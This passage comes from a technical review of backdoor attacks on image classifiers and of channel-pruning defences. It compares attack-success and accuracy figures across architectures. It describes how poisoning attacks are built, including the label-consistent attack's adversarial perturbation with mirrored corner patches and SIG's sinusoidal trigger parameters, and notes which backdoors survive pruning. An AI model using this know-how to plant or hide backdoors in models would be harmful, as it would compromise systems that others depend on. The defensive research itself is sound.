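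WaNet's attack success on Tiny-ImageNet was still 86.98% after ANP, which looks like evidence that the backdoor is widely spread. Zheng and colleagues gave the defenses that need clean images 5,000 of them. The table shows attack success for each defense, with clean accuracy in brackets, both in percent.

| Defense | WaNet | Input-aware | SSBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.98 (61.47) | 98.28 (61.40) | 99.78 (66.51) |
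| Fine-tuning | 99.96 (54.28) | 99.10 (52.39) | 33.19 (52.39) |
| FP | 100.00 (53.65) | 98.47 (52.67) | 31.96 (53.36) |
| ANP | 86.98 (54.82) | 4.67 (61.39) | 1.01 (60.98) |
| EP | 0.02 (60.53) | 0.60 (61.26) | 0.11 (64.20) |
| BNP | 0.01 (61.58) | 0.60 (61.30) | 0.01 (64.64) |

EP and BNP reduced WaNet's attack success rate to 0.02% and 0.01%, and BNP caused no loss of accuracy. Neither method retrains the network, so removing channels was enough to disable the backdoor. ANP lowered accuracy by 6.65 points and left the attack largely intact, which means it removed channels that matter for accuracy and missed some that carry the backdoor. Zheng and colleagues likewise conclude that ANP's principle for finding backdoor neurons doesn't work in this case.

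The thresholds also limit how many channels EP and BNP can remove. On Tiny-ImageNet, both used a cut-off of four standard deviations instead of three, and at most one value in 17 can lie that far to one side of the mean. Across the layers of ResNet-18, this allows at most 275 of the 4,800 channels (under 6%) to be removed, and the real number was probably much lower.

Sample-specific patterns don't explain ANP's failure against WaNet either. ANP worked against two sample-specific attacks, the input-aware attack and SSBA, on the same dataset, and WaNet uses one fixed warping field for all images.

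Retraining results are also a poor guide to how widely a backdoor is spread across channels. In the table, fine-tuning had no effect on WaNet or the input-aware attack. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned their own ResNet-18 networks on Tiny-ImageNet, also with 5% of the training data, attack success fell to 1.3% for WaNet and 1.72% for the input-aware attack. The trigger types, dataset and architecture were the same, so the difference must come from how the two groups trained or retrained the networks.

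### The input-aware attack under ANP

On CIFAR-10, ANP has been much more reliable against input-aware triggers. Wu and Wang tested it in 2021 with three amounts of clean data, under both all-to-one and all-to-all labels. Before any defense, attack success was 98.49% with all-to-one labels and 92.88% with all-to-all. The table shows attack success after defense, in percent, with fine-tuning at the lower of their two learning rates.

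| Clean images | Labels | Fine-tuning | FP | ANP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | All-to-one | 1.24 | 30.82 | 1.84 |
| 50 | All-to-all | 14.69 | 42.38 | 1.43 |
| 500 | All-to-one | 0.99 | 20.73 | 0.88 |
| 500 | All-to-all | 1.36 | 32.36 | 0.86 |
| 5,000 | All-to-one | 4.74 | 1.97 | 1.32 |
| 5,000 | All-to-all | 1.91 | 6.60 | 0.79 |

ANP kept attack success below 2% in all six cases. Xu and colleagues reported a similar result for the input-aware attack in 2024. After ANP at its default settings, the input-aware attack succeeded 0.44% of the time, compared with 13.84% for WaNet and 97.24% for a blended trigger. The input-aware attack survived pruning far less well than the fixed blended pattern, which suggests that varying the pattern does not make a backdoor hard to prune.

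Fine-tuning on only 50 clean images, without pruning, reduced the input-aware attack's success rate under all-to-one labels to 1.24%, but left the patch attack at 82.58% and the blended attack at 100%. This is possibly because an input-aware network has to distinguish an image's own trigger from another image's, and small changes to the weights may be enough to disrupt such a fine distinction. If so, the backdoor is fragile, but we can't infer from this how many channels carry it.

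FP did worse than fine-tuning alone in five of the six cases. With 500 images and all-to-one labels, clean accuracy was 91.57% after FP and 88.68% after fine-tuning, so the retraining in FP probably changed the network less. Retraining also obscures the effect of pruning in newer tests. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) includes WaNet and the input-aware attack, but its version of FP removes 10% to 95% of channels and then retrains for 100 epochs.

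## Clean-label attacks

In the eight-attack comparison, the best method had to remove 19 channels to stop the label-consistent attack, which uses a patch with correct labels, but only two to stop an attack that uses a patch with wrong labels. The labels may not explain the difference, because the two attacks also differ in other ways and pruning easily removes SIG, another clean-label attack.

### Why networks tend to ignore a correctly labelled trigger

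A network learns a trigger only if the trigger helps it fit the training labels. If an attacker puts a patch on a photograph of an airplane and keeps the label "airplane", the network can predict the label from the wings alone.

Training with cross-entropy loss raises the score of each image's labelled class in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network already gives that class. For a correctly labelled airplane with *p* = 0.99, this factor is 0.01. For a dog that is falsely labelled "airplane" and differs from correctly labelled dogs only by the patch, *p* might be 0.01, which makes the factor 0.99, or 99 times as large.

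Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, found that 75 patched images with wrong labels were enough to plant a backdoor on CIFAR-10. When they kept the labels correct and patched 1,250 of the target class's 5,000 images, attack success exceeded 50% for only one of the ten possible target classes.

*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) lists ways attackers get around this, including using strong, specially designed triggers and suppressing an image's own features. SIG uses such a trigger, and the label-consistent attack suppresses the image's features.

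### The label-consistent attack

Turner and colleagues made the airplane harder to recognize before adding the patch. They took a separately trained classifier and searched for the small change to the photograph that raised its loss the most:

maximize L(x′, y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The attacker changes a photograph *x* with true label *y* into *x*′, keeping the change within a limit ε. A person still sees an airplane, so the label looks right, but a network picks up features of some other class. If the network's probability *p* for the true label drops from 0.99 to 0.2, the training push toward that label, 1 − *p*, rises from 0.01 to 0.8. The attacker perturbs only the training images and adds just the patch at test time. With changes small enough to keep the labels plausible, 75 poisoned images gave more than 50% attack success for half of the target classes.

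Erasing the airplane completely works less well. When Turner and colleagues added random noise to the images before applying the patch, a little noise strengthened the attack, but heavy noise weakened it. They suggest that a network trained on nearly featureless pictures learns only a weak link between patch and label, which fails once the patch appears on a clear picture of something else.

Turner and colleagues also changed the position of the patch. Training usually includes random crops and flips, which made a patch in one corner almost useless. They therefore put a copy in each corner, mirrored so that flipping the image leaves the trigger unchanged.

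### The sinusoidal attack

SIG leaves the image's own features alone. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, added a faint wave to photographs of traffic signs. In column *j* of an image with *m* columns, every pixel changes by

v(j) = Δ sin(2πjf/m)

They used Δ = 20, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, and *f* = 6. This produced six faint pairs of light and dark vertical bands, identical in every image. On a CIFAR-10 picture, the pattern would repeat about every five pixels.

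This approach needs a lot of poisoned data because the real features stay easy to learn. Barni and colleagues estimate that it needs about ten times as much as an attack with wrong labels. In their digit experiments, which used a gradual brightness ramp instead of a wave, the attack with "4" as the target succeeded 23% of the time when they poisoned 20% of that class and 67% of the time when they poisoned 30%.

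The share of target-class images to poison also has an upper limit, because if nearly all of them carry the trigger, the network may come to require it to recognize the class. When Turner and colleagues poisoned the whole class, the network misclassified all of it whenever the trigger was absent.

### What differs between the two patch attacks

On CIFAR-10, Zheng and colleagues used random 3 × 3 patterns for both the label-consistent attack and the ordinary patch attack, BadNets, so the gap between 19 and two can't be due to a difference between patch and whole-image triggers. The gap also appears under all three pruning methods they counted.

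One remaining difference is that the patch appears with adversarial noise during training, so the network may learn both channels that respond to the patch alone and channels that respond to the combination.

The attacks also poison different images. BadNets puts the patch on images of dogs, ships and trucks, while the label-consistent attack puts it only on airplanes, the target class. BadNets also relabels its poisoned images as airplanes, which makes the target class larger. If all 4,500 poisoned images came from other classes, the number of images labelled "airplane" would double to about 9,000. Class size probably matters little. Wu and Wang trained a clean network on a similarly unbalanced dataset, and it was hardly more sensitive to changes in its weights than one trained on balanced data.

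The patch's position may also differ, but Zheng and colleagues don't state it for either attack. Wu and Wang put a checkerboard in all four corners for the label-consistent attack and in one corner for BadNets, while *Neural Attention Distillation* (2021) puts the label-consistent patch only in the bottom right corner. Four mirrored copies of a random pattern could raise the channel count, because a filter that matches one copy may not match its mirror image, but a 3 × 3 checkerboard looks the same when mirrored, so one filter could detect all four copies.

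The largest difference may be the number of poisoned images. Zheng and colleagues report a default poisoning rate of 10% for all attacks, which would mean poisoning nearly every airplane in a training set of 45,000 images. A network that misclassified every clean airplane, as in the experiment by Turner and colleagues, could not exceed 90% clean accuracy, but the network of Zheng and colleagues reached 94.99%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a 10% rate is impossible for a clean-label attack on one class, because each of the 200 classes makes up only 0.5% of the images.

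The poisoning rate for this attack is therefore probably a share of the target class. On CIFAR-10, that would be about 450 images at 10% and 45 at 1%. This also fits the attack's failure at 1%, because Turner and colleagues had only partial success even with 75 images.

If it is correct, the network with a count of 19 had a tenth as many poisoned images as the network with a count of two. Fewer poisoned images weaken the signals that EP and BNP rely on, and ANP has also struggled with a patch at a low poisoning rate. A fairer comparison would use a wrong-label patch on 450 images. Zheng and colleagues trained such a network, and at its default setting BNP stopped the attack but lowered clean accuracy by 2.81 points, compared with 0.85 points for the label-consistent attack at the nominal 10%. They give no channel count for the 450-image patch network, so the effect of the labels can't be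 separated from the effect of the number of poisoned images.

### Whether the trigger shares channels with the target class

The count may also be high because the network learns the trigger together with real features of the target class. The patch appears only on airplanes, so training could strengthen the response to the patch and to the wings in the same channels. A defender would then find few channels that respond only to the trigger, and would have to remove many that also respond to airplane features.

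*Temporal Poisoning* gives this explanation for why pruning fails on spiking networks, arguing that a clean-label attacker never edits the weights. But an attacker who uses wrong labels doesn't edit them either, so this doesn't explain why correct labels should lead to more sharing. The experiments also don't include a wrong-label attack for comparison.

The same paper has evidence that the trigger noticeably changed activity in the pruned layer. In a convolutional spiking network trained on handwritten digits, a detector called Spectral Signatures used the main direction in which the layer's average firing rates varied to find poisoned samples. It found all of them for two of the three triggers, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. However, pruning the least active neurons left attack success on that type of network unchanged.

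If sharing explains the high count, the channels that carry the trigger should respond more to clean airplanes than to other clean pictures. Removing them should reduce accuracy on airplanes in particular. Disabling the backdoor should also require removing fewer channels when the network learns the same trigger from wrong labels.

Zheng and colleagues don't report accuracy by class, but removing 19 channels with EP lowered overall clean accuracy by 0.13 points. Airplanes are a tenth of the test images, so unless other classes improved, accuracy on airplanes fell by at most 1.3 points. The channels could still be shared if other channels serve the same function, but the network did not depend on them to recognize airplanes.

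Turner and colleagues found more direct evidence against sharing by measuring the loss on poisoned images during training, with and without the patch. The loss was as low as on clean images or lower when the patch was present, but stayed high throughout training when it was removed. The network was therefore relying heavily on the patch and had not learned to recognize these images from their own features. In this respect, the perturbation makes a correctly labelled image work much like a mislabelled one. But the experiment measures only the network's output, so it can't show which channels detect the patch.

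Sharing doesn't require correct labels in any case, since the decoy attack in *Fine-Pruning* produced it on purpose.

### SIG under pruning

If correct labels made a backdoor hard to prune, SIG should be hard to prune too. Wu and Wang compared defenses against SIG and the label-consistent attack on ResNet-18. For each attack, they poisoned 80% of the target class, or 4,000 images. Before any defense, SIG succeeded 94.26% of the time and the label-consistent attack 99.94%. The table shows attack success after defense, in percent, with fine-tuning at the lower of the two learning rates.

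| Attack | Clean images | Fine-tuning | FP | ANP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-consistent | 50 | 50.25 | 1.35 | 0.23 |
| Label-consistent | 500 | 12.51 | 3.40 | 3.98 |
| Label-consistent | 5,000 | 1.56 | 1.97 | 3.65 |
| SIG | 50 | 12.59 | 0.13 | 2.85 |
| SIG | 500 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| SIG | 5,000 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.28 |

With 500 clean images, FP and ANP both cut SIG's attack success rate to about 0.3%. The FP result is weak evidence about channels, because fine-tuning without pruning did almost as well. ANP doesn't retrain the network, so its 0.28% is much better evidence that pruning removed the backdoor. It also lowered clean accuracy by only 0.24 points, from 93.64% to 93.40%. Clean labels alone therefore don't make a backdoor hard to prune.

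(Two of the figures for 5,000 images may be copying errors. The 0.86 for SIG and the 1.97 for the label-consistent attack match entries for other attacks, including their spread over repeated runs.)

Another experiment by Wu and Wang helps explain why ANP worked. They made small changes to the weights of a SIG network, chosen to cause as many errors as possible on clean images. The network assigned most of the images it got wrong to the target class. Small changes to the weights can therefore activate the SIG backdoor without the wave, and ANP looks for channels that are sensitive to such changes.

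Wu and Wang don't say how many channels ANP removed from the SIG network, and SIG is not among the eight attacks for which Zheng and colleagues counted channels. BackdoorBench's figures for SIG show how many channels ANP removed, but not the minimum needed to remove the backdoor. Removing a SIG backdoor may still require pruning more channels than removing a patch backdoor, even though the pruning reduces accuracy only slightly.

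The label-consistent attack was also fairly easy to remove in this comparison. After FP with 500 clean images, it succeeded 3.40% of the time, compared with 5.34% for the wrong-label patch, although ANP worked better against the patch.

Zheng and colleagues got very different results with the same architecture, dataset and number of clean images. Their label-consistent attack still succeeded 95.73% of the time after fine-tuning, 99.36% after FP and 11.76% after ANP. If they poisoned 450 images and Wu and Wang poisoned 4,000, the amount of poison could explain some of the difference. The pattern of the patch also differed, and perhaps its position. Two networks with a "label-consistent" backdoor can respond to the same defense in opposite ways, so the count of 19 may not apply to other versions of the attack.

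### Newer attacks with correct labels

Other clean-label attacks have been harder to remove than SIG. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) tested several defenses on Narcissus, which adds a smooth, specially optimized pattern to the whole image. Existing defenses could push attack success toward zero, but they lowered clean accuracy by 18 to 76 points. According to the paper, this happens because the pattern is spread over the whole image, so pruning or retraining has to overwrite features that clean images also use. But SIG also covers the whole image, and ANP removed it with little loss of clean accuracy, so neither full coverage nor correct labels are enough to explain the difference. Narcissus may be harder to remove because its pattern is optimized.

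In *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) come closest to testing the effect of the labels themselves. Their trigger is a small perturbation that pushes an image toward whichever class the attacker chooses. They used it to poison one CIFAR-10 training set with wrong labels and another with correct ones, then ran ANP on the networks trained on each, using 5% of the clean data.

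| Labels | Attack success before → after ANP | Clean accuracy before → after ANP |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 98.53% → 28.45% | 94.22% → 67.41% |
| Correct | 92.22% → 21.83% | 93.92% → 60.35% |

ANP damaged both networks badly. Accuracy fell about seven points further in the network whose poisoned images had correct labels, but the attack also succeeded less often in that network after pruning, so the results don't show that either backdoor was harder to prune. The two networks may also have been trained with different amounts of poison. In a separate test at high poisoning rates, Huang and colleagues used 10% with wrong labels and 50% with correct ones.

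This trigger is also a poor choice for testing whether labels cause sharing. It resembles the target class so closely that a clean network misclassifies about 75% of triggered inputs as that class, so the backdoor could use target-class features under either labeling rule. Some of the attack success left after ANP may not come from the backdoor.

SIG would allow a better test, because its wave was not designed to resemble the target class and works without an added perturbation. A researcher could put the same wave on the same number of images, train some networks with correct labels and others with wrong ones, and compare the pruning counts. For patches, *Wicked Oddities* (2024) avoids the perturbation by poisoning target-class images that are already hard to classify.

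## VGG, ResNet and compact networks

Nearly all the counts so far come from ResNet-18, and Iwahana and colleagues still mainly used it in 2025. Experiments on other architectures mostly report attack success and clean accuracy, so they rarely show how many channels a backdoor needs. The largest measured effect of architecture was on handwritten digits, where ANP removed eight units from a convolutional network and 560 from a fully connected one. Results for VGG and ResNet depend heavily on the defense and on how much it prunes.

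### What removing one channel does

VGG is a chain of 3 × 3 convolutional layers, with pooling layers in between that shrink the feature maps. Each layer receives only the output of the layer before it, so the signal from a removed channel can't reach any later layer. All information about the trigger has to pass through every layer, and a defender who completely blocks that information in one layer stops the attack.

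In ResNet, a shortcut carries the signal around each pair of layers and adds it to their output. Suppose channel 37 arrives with a value of 5 and the pair adds 3, for a total of 8. If a defender removes channel 37 from the pair's second layer, the shortcut still passes on the 5.

In ResNet-18, three filters add to each shared channel. Two are in the second layers of the stage's two layer pairs. The third is in the network's first layer for stage one and in the widening shortcut for later stages. The stages have 64 + 128 + 256 + 512 = 960 shared channels, so 2,880 of the network's 4,800 filters feed them. The other 1,920 are inside a pair and feed only the next layer, as in VGG. If all three filters carry the trigger's signal, a defender must remove the output channels of all three to silence the shared channel. In the third stage of ResNet-50, which has six blocks, the number could be seven.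 These are the maximums the wiring allows, and a trained backdoor may use fewer filters.

MobileNet-V2 uses blocks with three steps. First, 1 × 1 filters expand the input to six times as many channels. Then a depthwise convolution applies a separate 3 × 3 filter to each channel. Finally, more 1 × 1 filters combine the results into a small number of output channels. Removing an expanded channel leaves its depthwise filter with only a constant input, so the channels before and after that filter carry one signal, and removing either has almost the same effect. Removing an output channel does more damage because a block may have only 24 of them, and each feeds all 144 expanded channels of the next block.

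EfficientNet and MobileNet V3 also reweight their channels. In many blocks, a small side network takes the averages of all the channels and calculates a factor to scale each one. Removing one channel changes the side network's input, which can change the factors for all the others. Pruning could therefore affect channels the defender kept, although this is a hypothesis based on the design.

### Whether backdoors depend on shortcuts

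*Backdoor Defense via Suppressing Model Shortcuts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested the role of shortcuts in ResNet-18. Weakening the gradients through all the shortcuts during training hardly changed attack success or clean accuracy. A network can therefore learn a backdoor without much help from shortcuts, which fits with attacks also working on VGG.

A trained network may route the trigger through its shortcut connections. Yang and colleagues multiplied the signal in one shortcut at a time by a factor between 0 and 1. In some layers, this reduced attack success faster than clean accuracy. The layers where this happened were similar for a patch trigger and for WaNet, and were not necessarily the first or last layers, which many defenses target.

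Removing the selected shortcuts entirely cut the patch attack's success on CIFAR-10 from 96.96% to zero, but it also cut clean accuracy to 14.30%, so the network no longer worked as a classifier. On the traffic signs of GTSRB, the attack's success fell from 95.38% to 0.65%, while clean accuracy fell only from 98.25% to 97.61%. That network depended on the shortcut much more for the backdoor than for classifying ordinary signs. However, a shortcut carries many channels, so the experiment doesn't show how many of them carry the backdoor.

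### Channel totals

The two common versions of VGG have these totals in their convolutional layers:

VGG-16: (2 × 64) + (2 × 128) + (3 × 256) + (6 × 512) = 4,224

VGG-19: (2 × 64) + (2 × 128) + (4 × 256) + (8 × 512) = 5,504

MobileNet-V2 takes longer to add up because the expanded width depends on each block's input. In the standard layout, the totals are:

| Part of MobileNet-V2 | Expanded | Depthwise | Output | Total |
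|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | – | – | 32 | 32 |
| 1 block with 16 outputs | – | 32 | 16 | 48 |
| 2 blocks with 24 outputs | 240 | 240 | 48 | 528 |
| 3 blocks with 32 outputs | 528 | 528 | 96 | 1,152 |
| 4 blocks with 64 outputs | 1,344 | 1,344 | 256 | 2,944 |
| 3 blocks with 96 outputs | 1,536 | 1,536 | 288 | 3,360 |
| 3 blocks with 160 outputs | 2,496 | 2,496 | 480 | 5,472 |
| 1 block with 320 outputs | 960 | 960 | 320 | 2,240 |
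| Last layer | – | – | 1,280 | 1,280 |
| Whole network | 7,104 | 7,136 | 2,816 | 17,056 |

Versions for small images can differ by a few hundred channels. MobileNet-V2 has 3.6 times as many channels as ResNet-18 but fewer weights, with a little over two million for ten classes against 11 million. Each of its 7,136 depthwise channels carries the same signal as its input channel, so the network has at most 9,920 separate signals.

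The same percentage can therefore mean very different numbers of channels:

| Network | Channels | 1% | 5% | 50 channels as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-1 | 1,008 | 10 | 50 | 5.0% |
| VGG-16 | 4,224 | 42 | 211 | 1.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 4,800 | 48 | 240 | 1.0% |
| VGG-19 | 5,504 | 55 | 275 | 0.9% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 17,056 | 171 | 853 | 0.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 26,560 | 266 | 1,328 | 0.2% |

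If a backdoor used 50 channels in every network, its share would vary by a factor of 26.

### ANP on four architectures

In 2021, Wu and Wang ran ANP on ResNet-18, ResNet-50, VGG-19 and MobileNet-V2, all trained on CIFAR-10 with a patch backdoor. They pruned channels in order of learned mask value, lowest first, and averaged the results over five runs per architecture.

In ResNet-18, attack success was low only after pruning had removed 5% of the channels, or about 240. In MobileNet-V2, clean accuracy dropped sharply once pruning had removed more than 5%, which would be about 853 channels in the standard layout. If each of those channels belonged to a different expanded–depthwise pair, removing them would have cut off 8.6% of the network's separate signals, so the effective loss in MobileNet-V2 may have been greater than 5%.

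Wu and Wang plot curves for VGG-19 and ResNet-50 but give no values. They report that mask cut-offs from 0.2 to 0.5 gave high clean accuracy and low attack success in all four networks, so pruning without retraining could disable the patch backdoor in each. However, the number of channels below the same cut-off can differ between networks.

MobileNet-V2 also needed different settings. With ANP's usual perturbation limit of 40%, the optimization failed to converge, so Wu and Wang lowered the limit to 20%. They also trained this network for 300 epochs.

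Depth may contribute to the failure, but it can't explain it alone, since ANP converged with the 40% limit on ResNet-50, whose longest path has 49 convolutional layers. Depth could matter because changes in successive layers multiply. Increasing a signal by 40% in each convolutional layer would multiply it by about 220 over VGG-19's 16 layers and by about 40 million over MobileNet-V2's 52.

### Why ANP removed 240 channels from one ResNet-18 and four from another

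The 5% figure seems to conflict with the eight-attack comparison from 2022, in which Zheng and colleagues stopped an all-to-one patch attack on ResNet-18 after ANP had removed four channels. The experiments were similar:

| | Wu and Wang, 2021 | Zheng and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 3 × 3 checkerboard | 3 × 3 random pixels |
| Poisoning rate | 5% | 10% |
| Clean images for ANP | 500 | 500 |
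| Required attack success | "Low", with no number given | Below 10% |
| Channels removed | About 240 | 4 |

Both groups removed the channels with the lowest mask values first, so the default cut-off doesn't explain the gap. If Wu and Wang meant 1% by "low", their count at 10% would be smaller, which could explain part of the gap. The higher poisoning rate in 2022 might also have made the backdoor channels easier for ANP to find.

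The number of optimization steps makes only a modest difference. When Wu and Wang stopped after 20 steps instead of 2,000, they still had to remove 4% of the channels, or about 190, to reduce attack success to 6.28%.

Tied mask values could explain much more. ANP keeps mask values at or above zero, and Wu and Wang found that a group of channels ended up at exactly zero. If 200 channels tie at zero, ANP doesn't rank them, so a defender who raises the cut-off removes all 200 at once, even if removing four would have been enough. In the 2022 network, the four important channels may have had lower mask values than all the others. The published results don't include the individual mask values needed to check this.

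Another result from 2021 suggests that the 5% figure is a poor measure of how many channels carry the backdoor. Wu and Wang also learned masks without perturbing the network, using only the loss on clean images. Attack success again became low after about 5% of the channels were pruned, but clean accuracy fell much further than with ANP. ANP's perturbations spared useful channels but did not cause the important backdoor channels to be pruned earlier.

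The two counts are compatible if each is read as an upper bound. Removing four channels was enough in one network, while removing about 240 in ANP's order was enough in the other, where a much smaller set might have worked. Training differences between the networks could also explain some of the gap. Because the counts for two ResNet-18 networks differ by a factor of 60, comparing one group's count for VGG with another group's count for ResNet would be weak evidence about the effect of architecture.

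A researcher could narrow down the 240 channels by restoring them one at a time and removing a channel again only if the attack returns. One pass takes 240 trials. Running the same procedure on VGG-19, ResNet-50 and MobileNet-V2 would give counts that are much easier to compare than the percentages.

### Convolutional and fully connected layers

Architecture made a large difference on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Wu and Wang trained two networks on the same poisoned images, 10% of which had a square in the bottom right corner. One network had two convolutional layers followed by a fully connected layer, in which every unit receives every value from the layer before. The other had five fully connected layers. Before pruning, the attack succeeded at least 99.99% of the time on both networks, and clean accuracy was 99.34% for the convolutional network and 98.08% for the fully connected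 one.

| Layers that ANP could prune | Units removed | Units available | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, all layers | 8 | 560 | 0.32% | 99.22% |
| Convolutional network, convolutional layers only | 2 | 48 | 0.43% | 99.04% |
| Convolutional network, fully connected layer only | 150 | 512 | 4.42% | 92.48% |
| Fully connected network, all layers | 560 | 2,000 | 1.93% | 93.86% |

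One likely reason two convolutional channels mattered more than 150 fully connected units is that the convolutional layers come first. Each of their channels can send the trigger's signal to all 512 units of the next layer, so pruning the two channels stops the signal before it spreads.

In the network without convolutions, every unit in the first layer has its own connection to the corner where the square appears, so hundreds of units could each learn to detect it. Wu and Wang did not measure which units responded to the square, so both explanations are untested.

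A channel is also a larger unit than a neuron. If a channel's feature map has 10 × 10 positions, two channels contain 200 values, more than the 150 that ANP removed from the fully connected layer. Counting channels therefore makes the convolutional backdoor look smaller than counting individual neurons would.

### A much thinner ResNet

WideResNet-28-1 is deeper than ResNet-18 but much thinner, with only 16, 32 and 64 channels per layer in its three stages. If narrow layers forced a backdoor to share channels used for ordinary recognition, pruning should reduce accuracy more in this network than in ResNet-18. Zheng and colleagues tested EP and BNP on it in 2022, using CIFAR-10. The table gives attack success in percent and the change in clean accuracy in percentage points.

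| Attack | Success before pruning | Success after EP | Success after BNP | Accuracy change, EP | Accuracy change, BNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, all-to-one | 99.99 | 1.71 | 1.61 | −1.32 | −0.25 |
| Patch, all-to-all | 92.03 | 0.90 | 1.56 | −1.03 | −1.10 |
| Blended | 99.78 | 6.40 | 1.52 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Reflection | 97.28 | 0.74 | 2.87 | −0.42 | −1.24 |
| Label-consistent | 80.14 | 10.24 | 4.30 | −1.26 | −0.90 |
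| Input-aware | 88.08 | 1.87 | 1.86 | +0.65 | +0.42 |
| WaNet | 91.92 | 0.67 | 0.56 | +0.50 | +0.06 |

Attack success fell below 10% in 13 of the 14 cases, and the exception, EP against the label-consistent attack, was only slightly above 10%. The thin network lost an average of 0.42 points of clean accuracy with EP and 0.44 with BNP. Losses were similar on the wider ResNet-18 at the default settings and against the same seven attacks, averaging 0.44 points with EP and 0.40 with BNP.

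Zheng and colleagues give no channel counts for WideResNet-28-1, but the cut-offs in EP and BNP limit how many channels each method could remove. If they used the default of three standard deviations, each method could remove at most one channel from a layer of 16, three from a layer of 32 and six from a layer of 64, for a maximum of 81 across the network. The real numbers were probably lower, but even 81 is only about a third of the 240 in the 2021 ResNet-18 experiment.

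### Why ANP damages some small networks

ANP can reduce clean accuracy much more on a small network. Chai and Chen (2022), in *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*, compared ResNet-18 with a small VGG that has six convolutional layers. With 5,000 clean images, ANP lowered clean accuracy by an average, over the same five attacks, of 2.2 points on ResNet-18 and 18.0 points on the small VGG. With 500 images, the losses were 4.7 and 19.2 points.

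Chai and Chen suggest that removing a whole channel from a network with few layers also discards information that clean images need. They tested a version of ANP that reduces individual weights instead. For one attack on the small VGG, this raised clean accuracy from 47.08% to 70.82% with ten clean images, and from 66.38% to 75.63% with 100. With 500 images, the gain was only 1.55 points, and accuracy was still about ten points below its original level. Whole-channel removal may explain much of the damage when data is scarce, but little of it with 500 images. The new version also allowed partial reductions instead of all-or-nothing pruning, which may account for some of the gain.

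Chai and Chen also tested MobileNet-V2 and ShuffleNet V2, another compact design, with one clean image per class. ANP lowered clean accuracy by an average of 25.1 points on MobileNet-V2 and 25.9 on ShuffleNet V2. With the same amount of data, it lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 26.3 points. The comparison is rough because the attacks on ResNet-18 were different, but the shortage of clean images seems to matter more here than the architecture.

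Because the two compact networks have many layers and few weights, Chai and Chen propose that pruning depends more on a network's depth than on its size. The good results on WideResNet-28-1 fit this idea, although they come from other pruning methods. The digit network fits it less well, because it had only two convolutional layers and ANP lowered its accuracy by just 0.12 points. Digits are easier to classify than CIFAR-10 photographs, so a fair test would vary the number of layers on one dataset.

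### VGG-19 compared with PreAct-ResNet18

PreAct-ResNet18 is a variant of ResNet-18 that applies batch normalization and the activation function before each convolution instead of after it. Its convolutional layers have the same 4,800 channels. In *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the same eight attacks and the same defenses on this network and on VGG-19 with batch normalization.

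Before pruning, the low-frequency attack, which adds a smooth pattern to the image, succeeded 99.28% of the time on PreAct-ResNet18 but 13.83% on VGG-19, so a low success rate after pruning VGG-19 would be little evidence that pruning removed the backdoor. Across the other seven attacks, the average success rate after pruning with ANP was 33.9% on PreAct-ResNet18 and 1.0% on VGG-19.

This apparently strong effect of architecture may only mean that ANP pruned VGG-19 more heavily, since it lowered VGG-19's accuracy by 2.5 points on average, compared with 0.3 for the other network. *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks through Gradient-Based Model Pruning* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) supports this explanation. It reports tests of ANP on the same two architectures, with the same benchmark software and a 10% poisoning rate. The table gives its results for 100 clean images per class beside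 those of Lin and colleagues, who used 2,500 images in total.

| Attack and network | Source | Attack success after ANP | Loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended, PreAct-ResNet18 | Lin and colleagues | 84.90% | 0.47 points |
| Blended, PreAct-ResNet18 | Dunnett and colleagues | 3.59% | 6.99 points |
| Blended, VGG-19 | Lin and colleagues | 4.77% | 2.72 points |
| Blended, VGG-19 | Dunnett and colleagues | 1.85% | 5.94 points |
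| Patch, PreAct-ResNet18 | Lin and colleagues | 5.91% | 0.38 points |
| Patch, PreAct-ResNet18 | Dunnett and colleagues | 0.02% | 6.83 points |
| Patch, VGG-19 | Lin and colleagues | 0.48% | 2.03 points |
| Patch, VGG-19 | Dunnett and colleagues | 0.39% | 5.64 points |

When ANP lowered accuracy by six or seven points, the blended backdoor failed on both networks. The gap between the architectures fell from 80 points in the first set of results to less than two.

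Which architecture is easier to repair also depends on the defense. In tests by Lin and colleagues, RNP, which finds channels by damaging a network and then restoring it, kept an average clean accuracy of 88.99% on PreAct-ResNet18 but only 61.64% on VGG-19. Against the blended attack on VGG-19, clean accuracy fell to 26.92%, and the attack still succeeded 43.20% of the time. The VGG backdoors therefore look easy to prune with ANP but hard to prune with RNP.

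CLP may work less well on PreAct-ResNet18 because of the network's structure. Zheng and colleagues designed CLP to treat a convolution and the batch normalization after it as one step. In PreAct-ResNet18, the output of the second convolution in each pair is added to the shortcut, and the next batch normalization acts on the sum. Lin and colleagues suggest this mismatch as a reason for CLP's failures. The patch attack results fit this explanation, with 77.50% attack success after CLP on PreAct-ResNet18 and 6.61% on VGG-19, where every convolution has its own batch normalization. The blended attack results don't fit it, because the attack survived CLP on both networks, with success rates of 99.74% and 98.59%.

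### Weight changes and whole channels

Lin and colleagues' defense ranks channels by how much their weights change when the network unlearns its ordinary task. They train a copy of the network to make mistakes on clean images until its accuracy is about 10%, then add up the absolute changes in each channel's weights. The highest-ranked channels also tend to change most when a network unlearns the triggered images, so the defender can find them without knowing the trigger.

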